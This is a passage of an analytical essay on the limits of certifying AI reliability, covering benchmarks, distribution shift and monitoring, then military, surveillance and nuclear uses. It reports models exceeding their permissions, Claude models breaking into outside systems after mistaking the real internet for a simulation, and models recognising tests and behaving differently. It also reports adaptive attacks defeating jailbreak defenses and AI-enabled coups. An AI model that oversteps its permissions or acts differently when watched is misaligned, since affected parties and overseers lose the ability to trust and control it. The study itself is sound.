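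The horizons are also imprecise. METR's own margins of error often run to a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that how fast the horizons double barely changes under different assumptions, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. These uncertainties are acceptable in a chart of exponential growth, but they are too large for a certifier who has to say whether a system fails once in 100 tries or once in 200.

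Results from real work vary even more by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. As the title suggests, they did well at checking training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A buyer would learn very little about any of these three kinds of task from an average over them.

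*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. By Naam's calculation, 80% time horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because he had to convert scores from another index into time horizons and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But it is plausible that horizons are shorter on real work, because real tasks, unlike METR's, often aren't self-contained and often lack clear success criteria.

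METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the 80% horizon has done so. If that continues, models will soon do many tasks reliably that they now do only half the time. A company could then show that a frozen version of a model meets a limit of one failure in 100 by running 299 varied trials without a failure, but tasks with a limit of one in a million would still require three million such trials.

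## Do test results hold in conditions the tests did not cover?

Passing 299 trials without a failure rules out a 1% failure rate only for cases like those tested. Frontier models usually keep working when conditions change slightly, and newer models tend to lose less performance than older ones. But in studies from 2025 and 2026, their results also changed sharply after alterations that would hardly trouble a person.

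A system that handles each kind of case as well as it did in the test can still fail more often in use if more of the cases are hard. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. If 5% of the test cases are hard, it fails 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% of the time, or about 0.6%. In a hospital where 30% of cases are hard, the same system fails about 3.1% of the time. A certifier who knows the new mix can recalculate the failure rate, but not if the hospital also sees a kind of case that the test left out, because nobody has measured how often the system fails on it.

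### Why a good score may not carry over

A model learns any clue that predicts the right answer in its training data, including clues unrelated to the task. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. The network could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, so it could score well partly by using that information. On new X-rays from those two systems, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. This fell to 82% on X-rays from a third system.

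Frontier models have far more training data but still take shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers gave GPT-5 picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered about 81% correctly with the pictures and 68% without them. Some of its success without pictures is legitimate, since the text often describes the symptoms. But clinicians also picked out 175 questions that seemed to require the picture, and GPT-5 still got about 38% of those right without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. It may have remembered the questions or noticed how test writers phrase correct answers, neither of which would help it read a new patient's scan.

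Models that score the same on a test can also behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed this in 2020 by training sets of image models that differed only in their random starting values. The models scored almost the same on ordinary test images, so that test could not be used to choose between them. Their scores varied much more on distorted images and on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

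Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar case from November 2026 involving two leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks. On the alignment part of another benchmark, GDPx, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Yet most of the user feedback he collected on Astra was negative, and he found that it often misjudged what people wanted and did more than they asked. His evidence is informal, but a buyer who compared only the combined scores would have missed these differences.

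A developer may show that an updated model does as well as the old version on a fixed set of tests, even though the two versions would handle some untested cases differently.

### Opponents who look for weak points

An average failure rate is a poor guide to how a system will perform when somebody is trying to defeat it. If one input in a million causes a failure, random testing will probably need hundreds of thousands of trials to find that input, but an opponent who finds it can use it every time.

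In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues published an attack that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program was a poor player in general and won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the same method and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Measuring how well KataGo played against good opponents would not have revealed the weakness.

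KataGo's developers retrained it on positions from the attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested that defense and two others. All three worked against the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat them, winning 91% of their games against the retrained KataGo.

Language model safeguards have also often failed against attacks that their original tests did not cover, though some have become harder to break. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defenses against attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each specific defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that finding them was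 taking much longer. The time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

Seven hours may deter a bored teenager. An army that expects to face the same drone for a year can spend far longer.

### The same task, reworded or run again

Conditions can also change without anyone intending harm. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a database may start to format dates differently. Epic's sepsis model is an older example of a system used in a new environment, and it performed much worse in Michigan than Epic's own documents reported.

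*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and on 26 airline customer service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of it. In other runs, they made a fifth of the agent's tool calls fail at first, or changed date formats and the names of data fields.

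Consistency was measured separately from accuracy. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)².

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

A model that always fails at a task therefore gets the highest possible score for consistency. This is useful to a certifier, who can exclude that task from the approved conditions of use. A task that the model fails two times in five, for no visible reason, is much harder to deal with.

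Consistency was low across all the models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much faster.

Most models handled failed tool calls and new data formats well, although such changes break conventional software. Rewording caused more trouble. Some models did noticeably worse on requests that kept all the information but imitated the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and half-sentences. An airline's agent might therefore keep working through a database outage but mishandle a customer's hastily typed message. The newest models showed modest improvement.

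These results support only tentative conclusions because Rabanser and colleagues used just 26 airline tasks and one software setup for each benchmark, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out after the study. Tests can also contain errors. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as incorrect answer keys, in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, and accuracy rose considerably once those tasks were removed. A certifier who used the original set would have counted the test writers' mistakes as model failures.

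### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tested whether models reason through medical exam questions or recognize familiar answers. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers." A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions. A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, while one that matches the question to a remembered pattern will tend to pick something that looks close.

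All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 16, and Meta's Llama 3.3 lost 38. The two that lost least were the two trained to reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do.

With 68 questions, a difference of a few points between models could be chance. Doctors would probably lose some points as well, since it is harder to rule out every option than to spot the right one. The models were also nearly two years old by the end of 2026, and current ones may do much better. But patients' problems do not come with four options, one of which is guaranteed to be correct, and the loss of 38 points shows how badly an exam score can overstate what a model can do.

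### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

Nobody can test a model in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to surrender or give its opponent what it wanted.

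The most useful finding for a certifier is that adding a deadline changed how GPT-5.2 played. In games with no fixed end, the model was cautious and lost every time. When Payne set a deadline, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won 75% of the games. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have described it as restrained, perhaps too restrained. The deadline added no new weapon or enemy, and a tester could easily have left it out.

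These simulations don't show that a model advising a real government would recommend a nuclear strike. The models may have treated them as games. In Payne's simulations, the models had no population to protect and no general to argue with them, and 21 games are too few for precise rates. The simulations are better evidence that a model's advice could depend heavily on details nobody thought to vary.

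### One model, two scores

Even when the questions stay the same, a score depends on how the tester connects the model to the test. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results at several levels of reasoning effort. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports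 the 100% score.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Between September and November, OpenAI's improvements to the model added less than eight points to its best standard score. Switching to the adapted setup added about 30 points to the newer model's score. The adapted setup also cost less to run, and reasoning effort made almost no difference under it.

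*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes this in terms a little unfair to OpenAI, because the harness (the surrounding software) can't solve a game by itself. Both scores are genuine. The adapted one may be the better guide to what a customer gets, since a sensible customer would let the model keep its reasoning. But a hospital or an army that bought the model because of the 100% score, then connected it in the standard way, would get a system that had never achieved that score.

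The approved conditions of use need to specify the model, what information it retains, which tools it has and how much computation it may use. Changing the memory, tools or computation limit can affect reliability more than installing a new version of the model.

### When the test itself misleads

Test results can be doubtful even for the conditions the tests covered, because the model may have seen the questions before or may recognize that it is being tested.

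**Leaked questions**

Developers train models on internet text that includes many test questions and their answers. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Shanchao Liang and colleagues, describes a way to detect this on a popular software benchmark. They gave models the description of a bug, without any code, and asked which file contained it. The best model named the right file 76% of the time for problems in the benchmark but at most 53% of the time for problems from other projects. This suggests that models had memorized some of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, partly because leading models could reproduce some of its solutions.

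A certifier can keep its questions secret, as ARC Prize does with part of its test, but secrecy gives less protection each time the questions are reused. If a company retests each monthly update on the same hidden questions and releases only the versions that pass, it will gradually select models that suit those questions, even if nobody at the company reads them. The fixed test sets that make frequent updates practical therefore need regular replacement, which somebody has to pay for.

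**Evaluation awareness**

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each. Adding test cases will not solve this if the model can also distinguish those from real use.

Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked models to tell which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a test as more test-like than a real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

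Developers also count how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be being tested. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model did this in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. In separate tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behavior in models, the rate was 58% for Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. The two rates for Sonnet 4.5 do not conflict, because Apollo used different scenarios. Neither rate includes any cases in which the model suspected a test but did not mention it.

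By February 2026, Apollo had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and seen no serious misbehavior. But because the model frequently mentioned that it might be in a test, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that ordinary tests slightly understate how often it misbehaves.

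Evaluation awareness affects some certificates more than others. There is no obvious reason why recognizing that a patient is real would make a model less accurate at identifying a rash. The worry is greater when the certifier is testing whether a model will obey limits that interfere with its task, such as an order to stop.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's copy would do this. But a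 model that has practiced in a great many simulations, as a military model would, may not notice when the consequences become real.

**METR's review of Anthropic's risk report**

These doubts affect how far outsiders can trust a developer's own tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The argument relies partly on Anthropic's tests of how the models behave. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

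METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They had much less confidence in the alignment training and the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

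This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions when the company read it before publication. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such an unflattering assessment appear.

For certification, METR's reason matters more than its verdict. If a system is safe mainly because it is not very capable, each upgrade weakens the evidence for its safety, whereas improving a system should strengthen its reliability certificate.

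### Newer models, human mistakes and monitoring

Some evidence also suggests that models are getting better at handling unfamiliar conditions. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Developers knew about the test by then and may have trained on similar games, but a model that works out the rules of games it has not seen can do much of what certifiers worry models can't.

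Models are also getting better at staying within their instructions, at least in tests. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a real improvement, though zero failures in 50 cases would still allow a true rate of 6%. Two and a half months later, Mowshowitz described the next version as prone to doing more than users wanted. Either the newer version is worse in this respect or users give it tasks that the test did not cover.

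People fail in unfamiliar conditions too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed the plane was a fighter diving toward them, although the ship's equipment showed it climbing. Their years of training had not prepared them for those conditions. Nobody expects a crew to cope with every situation, so it would be unreasonable to demand that of an AI system.

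Some changes in conditions can be detected before they cause harm. Ali Kore and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-rays taken at Toronto hospitals before and after COVID-19 arrived. Software that compared new images with older ones detected the shift, although the diagnostic model's measured accuracy had hardly changed. A hospital could use such software to send unusual cases to a doctor.

A model's reported confidence might also serve as a warning, provided it is higher on tasks the model gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. If a model reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' average confidence had become much more accurate. Newer models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on the airline tasks,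 but not on the more varied general tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

Monitoring can also be slow. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, so the company did not find the fourth incident, which had happened in January, until August. It then checked roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A delay of months may be acceptable for a coding assistant, but finding an error that late would be of little use to people whom a drone had mistaken for soldiers.

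### Which conditions can a certificate hold fixed?

Approved conditions of use protect people only if someone can check that they are met before the system acts. Many conditions are easy to check. An operator can lock the model version and the setup. Software can reject a photograph from the wrong camera, a patient under 18 or a prescription for a drug that isn't on the list. Nolla's app replaces open conversation with a form, which removes most of the problems caused by rewording. In settings like these, certifiers can keep conditions of use fairly close to test conditions and send cases outside the limits to a person.

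Other conditions can be checked only in part. A clinic can control which patients it accepts but not whether a new disease arrives. It can still measure changes and stop using the model if they are large, as long as somebody has time to check for them.

Some conditions of use can be checked only by relying on the ability that is in doubt. For example, if a drone may attack only where no civilians are present, and its own model has to decide whether the people in the picture are civilians, the rule is only as reliable as the model. A limit on location or flying time is better, because a navigation system and a clock can enforce it even when the model is wrong.

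Combat combines most of the difficulties in this section. The enemy chooses many of the conditions and will look for ones in which the system fails. Tactics, uniforms and disguises change after the test. Armies can't reproduce real fighting in peacetime, just as tests on hard gravel didn't reproduce how the M85 bomblet would perform in Lebanon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that officials who want better evidence may look for a conflict in which to test their systems.

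Older autonomous systems depended on their designers to foresee each situation. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, Boulanin (2025) suggests that generative AI could instead apply general knowledge of the world to unforeseen situations, and might help a weapon recognize that a soldier is wounded or has surrendered. But he also notes a lack of robust methods for evaluating the reliability of these systems, and warns that a model trained on the wrong data could fail to understand a surrender in an unfamiliar language or culture. The ability to handle unforeseen situations makes these models attractive for combat, but it is also the hardest ability to certify, because testers can only set up situations that somebody has foreseen.

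Some military tasks are less open-ended than others. A gun that defends a ship against missiles far out at sea looks for small objects that approach very fast, and an enemy can't make a missile behave like a fishing boat without giving up most of what makes it dangerous. Physics therefore limits the cases the gun will face, which no rule could do in a city. Certifiers could reasonably approve such a system based on tests, for use within a stated area and with a crew ready to switch it off. For a system that has to tell fighters from civilians in a town, they could certify how it performed in a list of known situations, but they would have no sound basis for predicting its failure rate in the next battle.

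## Which prohibitions would stand even if the system never failed?

If engineers overcame these problems and built a weapon that never attacked anyone it shouldn't, people might still object to the weapon itself. Two attacks in Ukraine illustrate the difference between objecting to a weapon's errors and objecting to the weapon.

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones trained to find fuel tanks flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that their operators had no control over them, and that one miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. A drone that flew perfectly would not have killed them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* an earlier attack near Bakhmut, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this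 way. Those drones apparently did what their makers intended, so any objection to that attack must rest on something other than error.

### Who answers for a death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) offers one such prohibition, on autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft made the decision.

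The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and nobody can predict every choice a system will make if it learns from experience. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control what it decided. Putting the aircraft on trial would be pointless, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices in battle but cannot bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

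Most of this argument depends on the weapon's capacity to choose wrongly. A weapon that never did so would never bomb surrendering soldiers, so there would be no crime to try anyone for, and a commander would risk little by accepting responsibility for the weapon. But Sparrow also thinks someone must answer for every enemy death, including lawful ones, and a perfect weapon would not ensure that by itself. If no one does, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin." He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

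Other writers think people can meet it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, treats autonomous weapons like any others, for which a human must always be responsible. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, suggested in a 2013 report that armies could assign responsibility before using a weapon, record what it did and review every killing afterwards. Some philosophers would let a senior person accept responsibility in advance, even for acts he or she did not cause. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that Sparrow's picture is incoherent, because nothing can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. But child soldiers seem to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

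Assigning responsibility in advance would probably satisfy a court, but it does less to satisfy critics such as Elke Schwarz. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she argues that responsibility is a relation in which one person answers to another, and that legal compliance does not create it. A general who signs for 10,000 drone attacks accepts the legal consequences without thinking about any of the people who will die.

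### Asaro and Heyns on human judgment

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) separates the question of whether a machine could decide well enough whom to kill from the question of whether it should decide at all. Asaro argues that a human must make any state decision about someone's basic rights, and that there is "no measure of performance that such a system could reach" that would justify replacing the human.

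Asaro's reasons come from how law works. The laws of war require commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. No fixed formula converts one into the other, and Asaro believes the law requires a person to do the weighing, even if a machine could reach an acceptable answer. He makes a similar point about courts. If an infallible computer convicted a defendant, the verdict would be correct, but no person would have heard her argue that the rule should not apply to her.

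Part of Asaro's case was about what computers can do. He wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting legal interpretations, and that perhaps none ever would. Today's frontier models can do much of this, so that part of his case no longer holds up well, but his main principle doesn't depend on it.

The principle also rules out some systems that keep a human involved. Asaro writes that an operator who must approve a stream of targets without time to think "may be no better than an automaton." He would require that the operator have enough time, training and information to make a considered decision, and be accountable for it. A weapon could therefore count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and still fail Asaro's standard.

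Heyns was more tentative. He asked whether it might be "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. If so, he argued, no level of technical competence could justify using them. He wanted some person to feel the loss of each life. He also pointed out that soldiers sometimes show mercy the law doesn't require, while engineers would build a machine to meet the legal minimum. Engineers might be able to program some mercy, but a certifier who counts violations would give the machine no credit for it.

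### Is a machine worse than a bomb?

Many opponents express this objection in terms of human dignity. The strongest reply is that war already kills people impersonally; an artillery crew, for example, may never see the people its shells hit. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* raises the possibility that a precise autonomous weapon that kills at once offends dignity less than a crude one that leaves people to die slowly.

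*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets opponents the harder task of finding a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. Distance from the target doesn't qualify, because cruise missiles share it. Neither does the fact that nobody chose the particular victim, which is also true of landmines. Heyns could accept the comparison with landmines, because he thought governments banned them partly for this reason. But then the objection isn't specific to AI, and it may apply to more weapons than its supporters intended.

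In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow conceded that within a defined area, autonomous weapons might become more reliable than people at telling military ships, tanks and aircraft from civilian ones. He then drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person toward whom we are acting. When a robot decides to kill, no human has that relationship with the victim, however accurate the robot is. But if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it may have that relationship, just as an officer firing a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away does.

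Sparrow therefore relies partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime, even though it causes no pain, because it expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill people, and he reads it as evidence that most people already see such killing as degrading. He considers that enough to justify a ban.

A ban based on convention is unconditional, but it might not last. People who grow up with robot drivers and robot surgeons may come to feel that being killed by a robot is no more insulting than being killed by a missile.

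The dignity argument seems most persuasive when a machine has to judge individual people, and least persuasive when it picks out warships. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a narrower ban that fits this distinction, covering only autonomous weapons that target people. Sparrow drew a similar line in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), saying it was hard to get very worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armored vehicle, but easier to see something wrong with a model like Claude choosing targets.

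### Arkin's case for the machine

Arkin believes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain." Soldiers panic, seek revenge and shoot early because they want to survive. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can. And it need not fit new information to an existing belief, as people often do. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner. He argues that if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

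He described his own research as "baby-steps" and had tested his prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards, but called an outright ban premature.

Sparrow objects to the comparison with soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow suggests that the proper standard may be perfection when innocent lives are at stake. A commander could fairly reply that if the attack is going to happen, someone or something imperfect has to carry it out, and choosing the one that kills more civilians needs a justification.

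Arkin's argument depends entirely on robots making fewer mistakes than soldiers. So people who want to use these weapons need a trustworthy certificate more than anyone else, and the evidence from cluster munitions and frontier models suggests that one would be hard to get.

### A soldier's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos argues from his experience leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine gunners confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

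Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from the context.

Ramos's argument is mostly about what the systems can do, although he doesn't expect more data or computing power to solve the problem. A system that always knew what the child was doing would meet his objection. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, which suggests that he doesn't object to machine killing as such. His prohibition is therefore conditional, though he doubts that anyone will ever meet the condition.

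Arkin could use the same story, since Ramos was experienced and well equipped and still got it wrong. A machine might have done no better, because all of Ramos's sources pointed to the same conclusion. But it was immediately clear that Ramos was responsible for the mistake. A perfect weapon would make no mistakes, but it would still kill people, and Sparrow would still want someone to be responsible for those deaths.

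### Why accurate surveillance can be worse

Errors matter a great deal in surveillance. Suppose a government scans the data of 100 million adults to find 1,000 people who are planning attacks. If its system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, it will flag about a million, or 1,000 for every real plotter. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to one in a million, it will flag only about 100 innocent people. That should largely satisfy anyone who objected because of false accusations.

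The same system could look for union organizers or a journalist's sources, and it would find almost all of them. People have some protection today because watching everyone is expensive and works badly. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time staff and a large network of informants to watch a country of 16 million. Better AI removes that protection, and each gain in accuracy gives an abusive government more power over the people it correctly identifies. Amodei's main objection to mass domestic surveillance was of this kind.

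People may also change their behavior when they believe someone is watching. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Fear of surveillance is a plausible explanation, though the timing doesn't prove it. More accurate surveillance would give people no reason to start reading those articles again.

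The US Supreme Court has treated accuracy as a reason for more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations. Chief Justice Roberts compared such tracking to an ankle monitor and called it "near perfect surveillance."

Defenders of surveillance reply that police have always followed suspects, and that a warrant limits whom they follow and why. Accurate tools can also clear innocent people quickly. This is a good argument for targeted surveillance, which a ban on mass surveillance can still allow. A warrant requires police to have a reason to suspect someone before they search, whereas mass surveillance involves searching everyone to find suspects.

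A stronger argument for mass surveillance is that nobody can get a warrant for a plotter whose name they don't know. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined two surveillance programs. It found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. The other program targeted specific foreigners abroad, although it also collected some Americans' messages, and the board thought it was valuable. These findings favored targeted surveillance, but AI could make bulk data much more useful than it was in 2014. That would strengthen the case for collecting the data and also make it more dangerous to hold.

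Asaro suggests that his principle might extend to automated surveillance. Requiring a human decision would not go far enough, because humans made the decisions in East Germany's surveillance. The objection to mass surveillance is about how much a government should be allowed to know about everyone.

### Who may launch nuclear weapons?

One argument against letting AI launch nuclear weapons is that a single error would be intolerable. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system that acted on that report could have started a nuclear war.

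No test could show that such a system was safe enough. Even after 80 years without a false launch, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 3.7% a year. Testers could add millions of simulated attacks, but nobody knows how closely the simulations would resemble a real attack.

The other argument would remain even if the system never mistook a false alarm for an attack. Once the warning is certain, someone has to decide whether to kill millions of people in return. Two presidents who believed the same warning might reasonably choose differently, and there is no agreed right answer to grade them against. A certifier could therefore score how well a system detects missiles, but not the decision to retaliate. That decision belongs to a person whom a country has authorized to make it. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should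 keep control of it, and the Senate's proposed ban on launch decisions by AI follows the same principle.

The best reply is Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's 2019 argument that faster missiles may leave a president too few minutes to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system to preserve deterrence. A president could decide in advance to retaliate against a confirmed attack, and the machine would only carry out the order.

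If a president ordered retaliation in advance, a human would have decided, but without knowing who had attacked, whether the attack was deliberate or whether retaliation would still save anyone. The order might also outlast that president. Advance orders therefore weaken the principle that a human should decide, but they don't refute it. A country that relied on them would need to trust the system's detection completely, which raises the problem of testing again.

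### Forces that never refuse an order

Heyns's report repeats an observation that robots "do not question their commanders," whereas soldiers sometimes do. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their cooperation to seize power.

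If a reliable robot is one that always carries out its orders, greater reliability makes this danger worse, because an army of robots that broke down half the time would be much less useful to a dictator. One could instead call a robot reliable only if it refuses unlawful orders, and Arkin's work raises the possibility of giving robots a right to refuse. But the government that owns the robots may control both who decides what is unlawful and who can change the software.

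Human refusal is a poor safeguard, however. Soldiers have carried out most of history's massacres, usually under orders. Armies have also overthrown many elected governments, which obedient robots would not do on their own initiative. They could protect an elected president from rebellious generals, or keep a president who lost an election in power. Whether their obedience is safe depends on how well courts, legislators and voters control the person giving the orders.

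This danger depends on how many systems are deployed, which a certificate for a single system can't account for. A few dozen automatic guns on ships don't threaten a democracy, but a police force made up entirely of robots might, even if every robot had passed the same test.

### When a ban costs lives

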